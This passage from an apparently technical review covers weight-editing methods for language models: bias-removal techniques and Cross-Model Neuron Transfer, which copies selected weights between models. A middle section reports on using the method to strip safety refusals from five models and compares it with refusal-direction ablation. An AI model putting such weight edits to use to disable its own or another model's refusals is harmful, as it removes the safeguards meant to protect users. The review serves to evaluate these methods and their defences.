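| Model | Influence of stereotype on pronouns | WinoBias accuracy gap (points) | WinoBias accuracy (%) | SS for gender |
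|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 40.3 → 31.5 | 59.1 → 57.3 | 71.9 → 69.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 35.7 → 31.1 | 70.5 → 66.4 | 71.4 → 68.6 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 36.0 → 26.7 | 71.0 → 63.7 | 68.4 → 65.7 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 35.7 → 27.2 | 73.3 → 71.1 | 69.5 → 67.1 |

In the 7B model, more than three-quarters of the WinoBias gap remained. The gap can also narrow without the model improving on either kind of sentence. Half of the WinoBias sentences fit the stereotype and half contradict it, so the 30B figures imply that accuracy fell from about 89% to 77% on sentences that fit and from 53% to 50% on sentences that contradict it. The 13B model's gap also narrowed only because accuracy fell more on sentences that fit the stereotype, while the 7B and 65B models improved slightly on those that contradict it.

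For comparison, Limisiewicz and colleagues also tried MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, on the 7B model, treating an occupational stereotype as a set of facts to overwrite. This achieved little, lowering the stereotype's influence only to 0.209 and leaving the WinoBias gap at 40.5 points.

### BiasEdit: training a network to write the edit

DAMA calculates its edit from a chosen subspace. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains small neural networks, called editor networks, to produce the weight changes. It starts from a sentence with a gap, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", and three ways to fill it. "Soft" gives the stereotyped sentence s, "determined" the anti-stereotyped sentence a, and "fish" the meaningless sentence m.

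For a batch of such items, the method calculates how a small change to each selected weight would affect the model's unequal treatment of s and a. An editor network takes this gradient as input and outputs an update, which the method adds to the weights. During training, the language model stays frozen and only the editor networks learn. Their training minimises L_d + λL_r, where

L_d = D_KL(P′(s)‖P′(a)) + D_KL(P′(a)‖P′(s)) and L_r = D_KL(P(m)‖P′(m)).

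P is the original model and P′ is the edited one. The debiasing loss L_d penalises any difference between the probabilities of the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. It includes the KL divergence in both orders because one order alone would treat the two sentences differently. The retention loss L_r discourages changes to the probability of the meaningless sentence, and λ sets the weight of L_r.

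Xu and colleagues trained the editors on gender, race and religion together. They edited only the last matrix of the MLP, in one to three of the upper layers. The table shows the stereotype score (SS, where 50 means no preference) and the change in the language modelling score (LMS, which measures coherence).

| Model | SS, gender | SS, race | SS, religion | Change in LMS: gender, race, religion |
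|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 65.6 → 49.4 | 61.6 → 56.3 | 62.6 → 53.6 | −8.8, −5.1, −1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 → 48.6 | 64.2 → 55.9 | 62.4 → 47.4 | −4.8, −4.4, −5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 46.2 | 65.0 → 51.5 | 56.1 → 50.4 | −8.8, −8.6, 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 49.2 | 65.0 → 53.5 | 60.9 → 51.1 | −13.4, −11.8, −10.0 |

These reductions are large compared with those from older methods. In Llama 3 8B, the best older method, Self-Debias, left SS for gender at 65.5 and lowered LMS by 40 points. Two methods that project bias out of a model's representations had little effect on either score in the same model.

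Xu and colleagues describe the effect on general ability as small to none. That is fair for most of the models on three standard tests, where they lost at most 1.4 points, but Llama 3 8B fell from 70.0% to 65.2% on BoolQ. The description fits the drops in LMS less well, and the two loss functions may help explain them. L_d is zero whenever the model gives s and a the same probability, even if both are unlikely, and L_r keeps only m unchanged. Suppose each sentence's probability is one number, and s, a and m start at 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01. An edit that moves s and a to 0.008 and leaves m alone satisfies both losses perfectly, but the model now rates "fish" as more likely than either sensible word.

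The SS results also warrant some caution. The editor networks compute their edits from batches of test items, and the scores are averages over those edits, so the scores seem to show mainly how well an edit corrects the sentences used to compute it. This is easier than correcting a model once for all later use. Xu and colleagues also report the best result among several choices of layer.

### BiasUnlearn and the risk of reversal

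An edit can overcorrect and leave a model biased toward anti-stereotyped statements. When Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran BiasEdit themselves for *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Llama 3 8B's SS for professions fell from 68.4 to 40.3, a reversed bias about half as strong as the original.

Their own method, BiasUnlearn, trains a low-rank adapter for a few hundred steps on three objectives. It makes stereotyped sentences less likely, trains the model on anti-stereotyped ones, and penalises changes on unrelated text. For the forgetting objective, let r be the edited model's probability of a stereotyped sentence divided by the original model's. The loss is equivalent to the average of

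(2/β) log(1 + rᵝ),

where β is a constant. With β = 1, the loss is about 1.39 at the start, when r = 1, and 0.19 once the sentence is a tenth as likely. It approaches zero as r does, so the pressure to forget fades. Gradient ascent has no such limit, and it can ruin a model for that reason.

Forgetting stereotypes and learning their opposites both lower SS, so continued training could reverse the bias. BiasUnlearn guards against this in two ways. It mixes some anti-stereotyped sentences into the material to forget, so that part of the training pushes SS up. It also measures SS for each kind of bias on separate development data. When SS falls below 50 for one kind, the method swaps the two sets for that kind, and the model starts to forget the anti-stereotyped sentences and learn the stereotyped ones.

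The next table gives overall SS followed by the change in LMS. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) here means ordinary training on anti-stereotyped sentences.

| Model | Unedited SS | CDA | BiasEdit | BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.7 | 54.3 / +3.0 | 53.9 / −2.6 | 50.8 / −0.2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.3 | 52.6 / +3.6 | 54.2 / −3.1 | 50.6 / −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.2 | 47.6 / +1.7 | 45.9 / −13.6 | 49.9 / −1.4 |
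| Llama 3 8B | 67.7 | 55.2 / +4.3 | 45.2 / −26.1 | 51.7 / −0.4 |

BiasUnlearn brought SS closest to 50 in all four models and barely changed LMS. Liu and colleagues interpret CDA's higher LMS as a sign of overfitting, though its scores on this test look competitive. Results on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, support their interpretation. Mistral 7B's SS for religion on that test was 69.5 before any change, 71.4 after CDA and 51.4 after BiasUnlearn.

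Liu and colleagues also tested the method on GPT-2 Large with parts of it removed, training for 1,000 steps. The complete method gave an SS of 53.7 and an LMS of 93.0. Without the mixed-in anti-stereotyped sentences, SS fell to 44.7 and LMS to 86.8, so this safeguard did help prevent reversal. Without the penalty for changes on unrelated text, SS fell further, to 43.1. Removing the training on anti-stereotyped sentences reduced coherence the most, lowering LMS to 57.7.

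BiasUnlearn is a borderline case of post-hoc editing because it requires training, but the adapter it produces can be used as a plain edit. Liu and colleagues trained the adapter on a base model and then added it to the instruction-tuned version, much like a task vector. SS fell from 65.2 to 53.6 in the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and from 66.0 to 50.8 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. LMS fell by at most 1.2 points, and conversation scores barely changed. They conclude that a model acquires its social biases in pretraining and that later fine-tuning mostly doesn't remove them. If so, a developer could debias a base model once and apply the same change to models fine-tuned from it.

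### BiasGym: finding the parts responsible

In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) try to locate a stereotype in the model before removing it. A model rarely expresses a given stereotype consistently, so the parts responsible are hard to find. The researchers therefore add a token for an unnamed country to the model's vocabulary. They train only that token's vectors, using 500 short paragraphs that attach one stereotype to that country, such as always being late.

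The model then answers 100 pairs of questions, with the artificial token in one question of each pair and a real country in the other. For the questions with the artificial token, the researchers calculate how much each attention head raises the score of the stereotyped answer compared with the neutral one. They switch off the heads that raise it most, usually 30, by multiplying each head's output by zero. Setting the head's part of the layer's output matrix to zero would have the same effect and make the change a permanent weight edit. A second version of BiasGym steers activations without changing the weights.

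Islam and colleagues tested five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on open-ended writing about real countries. A judge model rated how strongly each text expressed a stereotype, from 0 to 3, and agreed with people 88% of the time about which of two texts was more stereotyped. Averaged over the five models, the rating fell from 1.18 to 0.51 with either the heads switched off or steering. Both versions also included a prompt asking the model to avoid stereotypes, which alone reduced the rating to 0.75, well over half of the improvement.

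A further experiment without the prompt better isolates the effect of the heads. The researchers switched off 12 heads that they had identified only with the artificial token, and the average rating fell from 1.18 to 0.87. Switching off 12 random heads reduced it to 1.03, so nearly half of the drop could come from switching off any 12 heads. The identified heads matter, but they are probably not the whole mechanism.

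Removing the heads also lowered MMLU accuracy from 61% to 56% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 68% to 65% in Llama 3.1 8B, but not in Mistral 7B. Islam and colleagues suggest that stereotyping is separate from factual knowledge inside the model, but the five-point drop in Llama 3.2 3B is hard to explain if the two are fully separate.

The method generalised to stereotypes that were not used to find the heads. On 66 sentences covering 45 other national stereotypes, the average rating was 0.42 in the original models, 0.16 with the prompt and 0.08 when the heads were also switched off. In a separate test on StereoSet, switching off heads brought SS to between 49.9 and 53.2 for gender, race and religion in two models. That comparison covers only SS, so it does not show whether the models stayed coherent.

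### Effects on other kinds of bias

Most of these experiments measured the biases that the edit was meant to reduce. In November 2025, Chand and colleagues published a test of what happens to other biases. They took ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters from seven families and tried to reduce one kind of bias at a time (gender, profession, race or religion) with each of four techniques. After each attempt they measured all four kinds of bias, for a total of 160 experiments and 640 evaluations.

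Three of the techniques don't change the weights. Logit steering, despite its name, removes a bias direction from the activations of the second-to-last layer. Activation patching does the same in the last five layers. Prompt debiasing puts an instruction and some examples of neutral statements before the text. The fourth technique, BiasEdit, does change the weights, and the researchers applied it to the second-to-last layer of every model.

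| Technique | Changes weights? | Runs in which SS fell for the targeted bias |
|---|---|---|
| Logit steering | No | 14 of 40 (35.0%) |
| Activation patching | No | 17 of 40 (42.5%) |
| Prompt debiasing | No | 18 of 40 (45.0%) |
| BiasEdit | Yes | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

BiasEdit was the only technique that clearly did better than chance, since a technique with random effects would lower SS in about half of the runs. But it had an advantage, because its editor networks trained on StereoSet items, while the two projection methods used short phrases such as "He is" and "She is". A lower SS can also mean that the bias has reversed, so it is not always better.

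BiasEdit's results also varied by far the most, from large reductions in SS to large increases, depending on the model and the kind of bias. BiasEdit was less reliable here than in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Possible reasons are that Chand and colleagues used pairs of sentences instead of single sentences with a gap, trained each editor on only one kind of bias, and did not choose the best layers for each model.

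All four techniques look worse when measured by ICAT, which combines SS and LMS and so includes coherence. ICAT for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Attempts to reduce bias about professions lowered ICAT for professions by 3.16 points on average, and attempts to reduce racial bias lowered ICAT for race by 1.70. These averages combine all four techniques, so they don't show how BiasEdit performed on its own.

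ICAT also became significantly worse for untargeted biases in 31.5% of the evaluations. Targeting race, for instance, lowered ICAT for professions by 3.20 points on average, almost exactly as much as targeting professions did. The best and worst side effects both involved religion. Chand and colleagues suggest that models learn religion together with ethnicity, gender roles and occupations, so an edit to one disturbs the rest. StereoSet's small number of items on religion may also contribute.

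Editing a model to reduce one bias can also reduce another. The three largest such reductions in SS all came from BiasEdit. LMS also rose in two of them, but in the third it fell by more than 20%, so that drop in SS may reflect damage to the model more than a gain in fairness.

Across all techniques, the average language modeling score (LMS) fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more. The average stereotype score (SS) rose in Gemma 2B and DeepSeek 7B. Qwen2.5 3B became more biased and less coherent.

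Chand and colleagues' results show that side effects are common and hard to predict. That is enough to justify testing every category, but it is a weaker claim than their conclusion that every attempt to reduce bias involves a trade-off. Fine-tuning can have more favourable side effects. Lan and colleagues trained five small English and French models to reduce only gender and racial bias, then tested seven other categories on CrowS-Pairs. SS moved closer to 50 in 26 of the 35 combinations of model and category and further away in nine. In BERT, for example, it improved from 71.4 to 43.8 for religion but worsened from 55.2 to 63.2 for age.

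An editor can also target all the listed biases at once, as BiasEdit and BiasUnlearn normally do. If the model gets worse on any category, that then shows up during training. This doesn't protect groups that the data leave out, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the existing data sets omit many countries, ethnicities and religions.

### Do stereotype tests measure bias?

Nearly all of this evidence depends on StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs. One StereoSet item begins "My neighbor is Hispanic." The stereotyped continuation is "He doesn't speak English", and the anti-stereotyped one is "He went to college and is a teacher." The two also differ in length and subject. A model might assign the first a higher probability whatever the neighbour's ethnicity, and the item would still count as evidence of bias. Changing the neighbour's ethnicity while keeping the continuation fixed would be a cleaner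 test.

StereoSet tests a model on the same items before and after an edit, so their flaws partly cancel in the comparison. SS therefore measures a change in bias more reliably than it measures how biased a model is. But this doesn't justify a target of exactly 50. If an unbiased model would score 55 because of how people wrote the sentences, an edit that reaches 50 has introduced a small bias in the other direction.

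Good scores on StereoSet may also partly reflect training on similar examples, since BiasEdit, BiasUnlearn and BiasGym all trained on one part of the data set and were tested on another. Xu and colleagues made sure that the words filling the gaps did not appear in both parts. All three groups also tested on CrowS-Pairs, which has some value as a check because the two data sets differ. Liu and colleagues point out, for example, that StereoSet divides race by nationality and CrowS-Pairs by skin colour. BiasUnlearn brought Llama 3 8B's SS on CrowS-Pairs from 74.3 to 52.4 for religion and from 60.3 to 49.6 for gender. But like StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of prepared sentences, so it can't show whether the model writes or decides more fairly. BiasGym's ratings of open-ended writing are better evidence of that.

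The main argument for StereoSet is practical. It covers four kinds of bias, needs no human judges, and includes unrelated sentences that can reveal when an edit reduces bias by ruining the model. This makes it useful for rejecting bad edits, but passing it is not enough to show that a model is fair.

### From preferences to decisions

Removing a model's built-in bias makes its decisions fairer only to the extent that the two are related. Earlier studies, mostly of fine-tuned models that fill in missing words, found little connection between built-in bias and behaviour on tasks. Sivakumar and colleagues suspected that this was partly because those studies used different metrics for the two, so they measured both by the difference in how often a model chooses an occupation when a WinoBias sentence contains "he" and when it contains "she".

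The researchers first measured bias using the probabilities the model gave to each occupation, then by asking the model multiple-choice questions. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two measures was at least 0.94 in each of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The pattern of bias therefore stayed much the same, but the size of the bias could change. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers asked a direct question.

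Prompts that told models to avoid bias did not reliably break this link. The most successful prompt replaced gendered terms with neutral placeholders before asking the original question. It cut the average difference in Llama 3 8B from 27.8% to 5.7% and the correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed above 0.9 in Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore recommend correcting the underlying model, which is an argument for editing weights.

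A correlation cannot show that removing the preference would remove the unequal behaviour. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes, and they used the same sentences for both measurements, which makes a high correlation more likely. DAMA comes closer to a causal test. It removed almost all of the stereotype's influence on one kind of pronoun choice in LLaMA 7B, but most of the bias in a related task remained. BiasUnlearn is more encouraging because it reduced bias in question answering as well as in sentence probabilities.

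Bias appears mainly where the evidence is unclear. With a direct question, Llama 3 70B's average difference was 17.1% for sentences in which the pronoun could refer to either person and 2.7% for the rest. Liu and colleagues also found much higher bias in questions whose context did not settle the answer. In hiring, the equivalent would be choosing between two candidates with similar records, where a small preference could decide the outcome.

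None of the experiments above involves a hiring decision. A direct test would ask the model, before and after the edit, to choose between pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a woman's name and the other a man's. If the unedited model chose the woman in 65 of 100 pairs for a nursing job and the edited model chose her in 51, the edit would have reduced unequal treatment in that setting. A model that chose at random would get a similar result, so the test would also need pairs in which one applicant is clearly better qualified.

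## One method tried on all three uses

Almost every method described so far serves only one of the three uses. Cross-Model Neuron Transfer (CNT), which Zhao and colleagues published in March 2026, copies a small share of the weights of one model, the donor, into another, the recipient. They tried it on all three. Despite its name, CNT copies individual weights, not whole neurons. Methods that add a safety vector shift weights throughout the model, but CNT leaves nearly all of the recipient's weights exactly as they were. If M is 1 for each weight to be copied and 0 for the rest, the edited model is

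θ′ = θ_r ⊙ (1 − M) + θ_d ⊙ M,

where θ_r and θ_d are the weights of the recipient and the donor.

The formula has a precedent in "model grafting", which *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) defines as copying a chosen region of a fine-tuned model's weights into the pretrained model it came from. A good region is tiny, but grafting it still recovers the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. In CNT, neither model has to be a fine-tuned version of the other.

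Adding safety is the clearest example of how CNT works. Hermes 2 Pro, a community-made version of Llama 3 8B with more than 600,000 downloads, has little safety training. Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat model, reliably refuses harmful requests. The aim is to give Hermes the Instruct model's refusals and leave the rest of Hermes unchanged.

### Choosing a compatible donor

The donor must have the same architecture as the recipient, so that every weight has a counterpart in the same position. A shared architecture is not enough, because weights in the same position can do different things in the two models.

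Zhao and colleagues measure compatibility with the neuronal transfer rejection rate (NTRR). They copy a random 10% of the donor's weights into the recipient and calculate the average KL divergence between the recipient's predictions before and after the copy. They repeat this with other random sets of weights and take the mean. A low NTRR means the donor's weights barely change the recipient's predictions.

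NTRR averaged 0.013 among Llama 3 8B and models derived from it, including Hermes, and 0.039 between those derivatives and Llama 3.1 8B, a later model with the same architecture. If a model gave two words equal chances, a divergence of 0.013 would shift them to about 58% and 42%, and one of 0.039 to about 64% and 36%. When the researchers tried two donors on one recipient, the donor with about four times the NTRR left the recipient's MMLU score more than two points lower. The distance between two models' weights takes less computation to measure than NTRR and requires no test texts. Its rank correlation with NTRR was 0.77.

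Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the Yu and colleagues who developed ReFAT, give a more extreme example of incompatibility in *Language Models are Super Mario*. They studied WizardCoder 13B, a programming model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which was made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of mostly code-related text. When they reset a random 10% of WizardCoder's weights to Llama 2's values and slightly enlarged the remaining differences to compensate, its score on a programming test fell from 63.4% to zero. WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but they often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. A shared ancestor therefore does not guarantee compatibility if heavy training came in between.

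NTRR alone is not enough to choose a donor, because a copy of the recipient would have a perfect score of zero but contribute nothing. The donor must also behave differently from the recipient on the function in question, which conflicts to some extent with the need for a score near zero.

### Paired requests

CNT next needs requests on which the two models behave differently. Harmful requests work, but comparing them with arbitrary harmless ones would mix harmfulness with other differences, such as subject. For example, comparing "How to perform a phishing attack?" with a question about cooking might pick out weights that deal with computer security.

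Zhao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o mini rewrite each harmful request to remove only the harmful element, keeping the grammar, topic and context. The phishing request became "How to protect against phishing attacks?" Nobody has to write example answers to either version of a request, which is the method's main practical advantage over fine-tuning.

The number and type of requests used for the edit made little difference when strengthening Hermes's safety alignment. Its refusal accuracy, the share of 600 harmful and harmless requests that it handled correctly, was 94.7% after an edit based on 128 pairs, 95.2% with 64 and 93.5% with 32. In a separate comparison with 64 pairs, accuracy was 95.0% with a varied set, 93.2% with only commands and 94.0% with a set that left out illegal activities. With 600 test requests, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so most of these differences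 could be due to chance.

### Scoring weights along the path between two models

CNT then gives each weight a score for how much copying it should help. The calculation starts from a loss with two parts,

L(θ) = L_g(θ, θ_d) + L_¬g(θ, θ_r).

The left-hand part corresponds to the target condition and measures how far a model with weights θ is from the donor's answers to harmful requests. The right-hand part corresponds to the preservation condition and measures how far the model is from the recipient's own answers to the harmless counterparts. Both use cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Because the harmless counterparts all concern subjects close to the harmful ones, the preservation part mostly guards against over-refusal. Protecting unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic and poetry, depends on keeping the edit small.

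Hermes and Llama 3 8B Instruct are separate points in the space of possible weights, and no training run connects them. CNT draws a straight line from recipient to donor and divides it into N equal steps,

θ⁽ᵏ⁾ = θ_r + (k/N)(θ_d − θ_r).

The score of weight i is

A_i = −(Δθ_i/N) Σₖ ∂L(θ⁽ᵏ⁾)/∂θ_i,

where Δθ_i is the donor's value minus the recipient's and k runs from 1 to N. At each step the method calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in the weight, multiplies that slope by the length of the step, and adds up the results. The minus sign makes a score positive when moving towards the donor reduces the loss.

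For example, suppose a model has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and the loss (θ₁ − 1)². The recipient is at (0, 0) and the donor is at (1, 1). The loss does not depend on θ₂, so the slope for θ₂ is zero everywhere and θ₂ scores 0, even though the two models differ as much in θ₂ as in θ₁. The slope for θ₁ is 2(θ₁ − 1). With four steps, the calculation is as follows.

| Step | θ₁ | Slope | Contribution to score |
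|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.75. Moving from the recipient to the donor reduces the loss from 1 to 0, so the ideal score is 1. With N steps the score is 1 − 1/N, or 0.9 for ten steps and 0.99 for a hundred. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for sums of this kind, the gap between the total of the scores and the true change is exactly the numerical integration error, so the missing 0.25 comes only from taking large steps.

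A slope taken at a single point can be much less accurate. The slope is −2 at the recipient, which would give θ₁ a score of 2, and 0 at the donor, which would make θ₁ look irrelevant. The second error is a risk for CNT because the donor matches itself perfectly, so the target part of the loss is always flat there.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) developed the general technique, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image. They prove that the scores add up to the total change in the model's output, and they typically compute them in 20 to 300 steps. CNT applies the same kind of sum to weights.

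That guarantee applies to moving all the way from recipient to donor, but CNT copies only a small part of the donor. Suppose the loss were 1 − θ₁θ₂, with the same start and end. With many steps, each weight would score about 0.5. But copying only θ₁ leads to (1, 0), where the loss is still 1, so copying θ₁ helps only if θ₂ is copied too. A high score identifies a promising weight, but only testing the edited model can show whether the chosen weights work together. The scores also depend on intermediate models that nobody trained. If the donor and recipient are incompatible, those models may not work at all, and their slopes would be a poor guide to which weights to copy.

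CNT ranks all the weights by score and copies the top p%. To choose p, it starts with a fairly large value and halves it repeatedly, testing the edited model's refusal and general ability each time. When the model fails either test, CNT uses the last value that passed both. In Hermes, refusal accuracy rose as CNT copied more weights, up to a point, then levelled off or declined. Zhao and colleagues think this happens because a large set of copied weights is less compatible with the recipient model.

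With 128 pairs, the procedure took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor, including about an hour for scoring. With 32 pairs, it took less than an hour.

### Results for adding safety

Zhao and colleagues strengthened the safety alignment of Hermes and a Salesforce model derived from Llama 3 8B, using Llama 3 8B Instruct as the donor for both. They compared CNT with Model Surgery, which edits weights to steer a model away from toxic text, and with a low-rank adapter trained on 2,000 refusals and 4,000 ordinary examples. The table gives changes in percentage points.

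| Recipient | Method | Refusal accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | Low-rank adapter | +34.34 | −0.22 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | Model Surgery | +26.67 | −4.50 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | CNT | +44.67 | +0.23 |
| Salesforce model | Low-rank adapter | +33.50 | −0.16 |
| Salesforce model | Model Surgery | +30.83 | −12.48 |
| Salesforce model | CNT | +37.00 | +0.28 |

CNT achieved the largest gain in both models. It copied about two million weights (0.023%) in Hermes and about one million (0.012%) in the Salesforce model. The gains on MMLU are too small to count as improvements, but they are good evidence that the edit did not harm the kind of knowledge MMLU tests.

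Refusal accuracy normally doesn't show how a model's errors divide between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones, but the published numbers for Hermes limit the possible split. Its accuracy rose 44.67 points to about 94.7%, so it started at about 50%, the score of a model that answers everything. After the edit, Hermes handled about 32 of the 600 requests wrongly. Even if all of these errors were of one kind, it would have refused only about 11% of the 300 harmless requests or answered only about 11% of the 300 harmful ones. So the edit did not make Hermes refuse everything. The harmless requests may have been easy, though, and borderline requests like those in XSTest would be a harder test.

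Model Surgery's results are worse than the table suggests, because more than 40% of its answers to harmful requests were garbled or irrelevant. When asked how to make drugs at home, the edited model repeated a few word fragments. Zhao and colleagues attribute the model's higher refusal accuracy to less toxic output rather than a tendency to refuse, so some of the measured gain may come from answers that users would not recognise as refusals.

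The adapter is a stronger alternative to CNT. It trailed CNT by ten points in Hermes but by only 3.5 in the Salesforce model, or 21 of the 600 requests. It took about an hour to train, no longer than CNT. CNT's advantage is that it needs no examples of refusals, because the donor model's developer has already trained it to refuse.

A comparison with other ways of using the same donor would have been more informative. Zhao and colleagues left out model merging because, they said, it usually requires models trained for a single task. But merging a model with its aligned relative doesn't require a single-task model, nor does adding a whole-model safety vector, and both methods have restored refusal in versions of Llama 3 8B. Zhao and colleagues' results show that an editor can import safety from Llama 3 8B Instruct by copying very few weights, but not whether selecting those weights so carefully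 gives a better model than a simple average would.

### Results for removing safety alignment

Zhao and colleagues also tested disalignment, on five models. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Model | Refusal rate | Harmful-response rate | MMLU | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −99.0 | +91.3 | −0.18 | +0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −97.3 | +76.0 | −0.81 | +5.13 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | −72.7 | +63.7 | +0.12 | −1.38 |
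| Yi 1.5 6B | −52.0 | +65.7 | −6.21 | −2.88 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite 16B | −87.0 | +87.3 | +0.20 | −1.68 |
| Average | −81.6 | +76.8 | −1.37 | −0.11 |

These figures are changes in refusal rate, so a smaller drop does not necessarily mean a more resistant model. Mistral Nemo still refused only about 1% of harmful requests after a similar edit, which, given the size of its drop, implies that it refused about three-quarters of them before.

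Both averages for general ability are misleading. Yi accounts for most of the loss on MMLU, where the other four models lost less than 0.2 points on average. On NQ-Open, which requires the model to produce an answer itself, an unexplained gain of five points in Llama 3.2 3B almost cancels the other four models' losses, which averaged 1.4 points. A model therefore usually seems to lose almost nothing on multiple-choice questions and a little more on open ones.

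Zhao and colleagues attribute Yi's loss to a poorly matched donor, with an NTRR of 0.043 compared with an average of 0.013 for the other models. That may be part of the cause, but Yi also lost MMLU points under two methods that don't use a donor. It lost 5.64 points when they removed its refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues do, and 7.24 when they removed low-rank components, as Wei and colleagues do. Refusal may be more entangled with other abilities in Yi than in the other models.

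Across all five models, removing the refusal direction lowered MMLU scores by almost the same amount as CNT did (1.38 points) and slightly raised NQ-Open scores. It reduced refusals by 77.1 points, close to CNT's figure, but raised the harmful-response rate by only 58.8 points. Removing low-rank components lowered MMLU scores far more, by an average of 13.5 points in the four models where the researchers could apply it. Another baseline, emulated disalignment, changes the model's output while it runs and leaves the weights alone. It produced more harmful responses than CNT in Llama 3.2 3B, so the paper's claim that CNT consistently outperforms its baselines is slightly too strong.

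As a defence, Zhao and colleagues suggest training models to spread the computations behind refusal over more weights and layers. An edit would then have to change more of the model and would probably damage it more. They did not test this. *SafeNeuron* (2026) similarly attributes the fragility of safety alignment to its reliance on a few internal units, and to training that shapes what a model writes without constraining the mechanism that produces it. The longer, more varied refusals that Abu Shairah and colleagues tested may work partly by spreading refusal across more of the model.

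### Why replacing weights worked where deleting them did not

Zhao and colleagues found that deleting the weights CNT had selected in Llama 3 8B harmed the model's general ability but left its refusals intact. When they replaced those weights with the donor's values instead, the model refused only 0.7% of harmful requests.

The researchers suggest that a behaviour can reach the output by several routes. Deleting the weights on one route removes only that route's contribution. The donor's weights may also produce "counter-activations", which cancel what the other routes contribute. For example, suppose a model gives long answers whenever a certain signal exceeds 5, and two routes each contribute 6 to it. Deleting the first route's weights leaves a signal of 6, so the answers stay long. If a donor's weights make the first route contribute −3 instead, the signal falls to 3 and the answers become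 short.

They present this as speculation and did not measure the activations that would confirm it. A simpler explanation may account for part of the result. CNT scores each weight by the effect of moving it towards the donor's value, but deletion sets the weight to zero, which may lie in the opposite direction. If a weight is 0.020 in the recipient and 0.022 in the donor, replacement raises it by 0.002 and deletion lowers it by 0.020. A good score for the first change is no reason to expect the second to help. The comparison therefore favours replacement, because the weights were chosen for it. Wei and colleagues chose weights for deletion, and deleting them disabled most refusals in Llama 2 Chat, so deletion can work on a suitable set.

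The same numbers help explain why deletion does more damage than replacement. Deletion changes that weight ten times as much, and the new value is unrelated to anything the other layers have learned to work with. Yu, Yu and colleagues found the same contrast on a much larger scale, in experiments unrelated to safety. Setting a random 10% of the weights of WizardLM 13B to zero reduced its score for following instructions from 67.2 to 8.6. In a related mathematics model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.2% to 0.4%. But they could return about 90% of a fine-tuned model's weights to their pretrained values without much loss if they multiplied the remaining differences from the pretrained values by ten to compensate. Most of these differences were smaller than 0.002.

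Those experiments chose weights at random, so they concern general ability and cannot show why one behaviour disappears and another survives. They do make it much less surprising that replacing a weight with a value from a closely related model is safer than setting it to zero. This advantage did not hold in the WizardCoder result, where values from a distantly related model were as destructive as deletion.

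### Removing a bias that the researchers had put in

Zhao and colleagues tested bias removal on a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that they had fine-tuned on StereoSet's development data to make it more stereotyped. The original model was the donor, and they used the same development data to locate the weights to copy. They compared CNT with copying the same number of random weights, and with copying the weights to which the biased model's output was most sensitive.

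| Model | SS | ICAT | MMLU | Implied LMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (donor) | 65.66 | 63.53 | 68.32 | 92.5 |
| Biased model (recipient) | 77.47 | 43.65 | 67.50 | 96.9 |
| Random weights copied | 77.12 | 44.31 | 67.67 | 96.8 |
| Most sensitive weights copied | 75.48 | 47.28 | 67.76 | 96.4 |
| CNT | 64.73 | 63.22 | 68.25 | 89.6 |

CNT undid the implanted bias completely, while the other two selections hardly changed it. This is good evidence that the scores identify relevant weights. The comparison with sensitive weights is weaker evidence that scoring along the whole path between the models helps, because sensitivity ignores how far the donor's value differs from the recipient's. Copying a weight that strongly affects the output has almost no effect if its value is nearly the same in both models. A fairer comparison would multiply each weight's sensitivity at a single point on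 the path by the difference between its two values.

The edit brought the stereotype score back to 64.73, which is roughly where it was before the researchers biased the model and still far from 50. Zhao and colleagues call the donor unbiased, but its own score was 65.66. Because CNT copies weights from the donor, it cannot be expected to make a model much fairer than the donor, and a widely available model with a score near 50 may be hard to find. The owner could also have simply gone back to the original model. Copying selected weights would be worthwhile if the fine-tuning had also taught the model something useful, but the experiment did not include such training.

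Implanting bias with StereoSet also changes what the test measures. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) deliberately provides no training set because providing one "defeats the purpose" of measuring the biases of pretrained models. A model fine-tuned on StereoSet items may learn a habit of choosing the stereotyped option in this format, which could be much easier to locate and undo than associations absorbed during pretraining.

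The last column of the table is arithmetic, because the paper does not report the language modelling score. Rearranging the formula for ICAT gives

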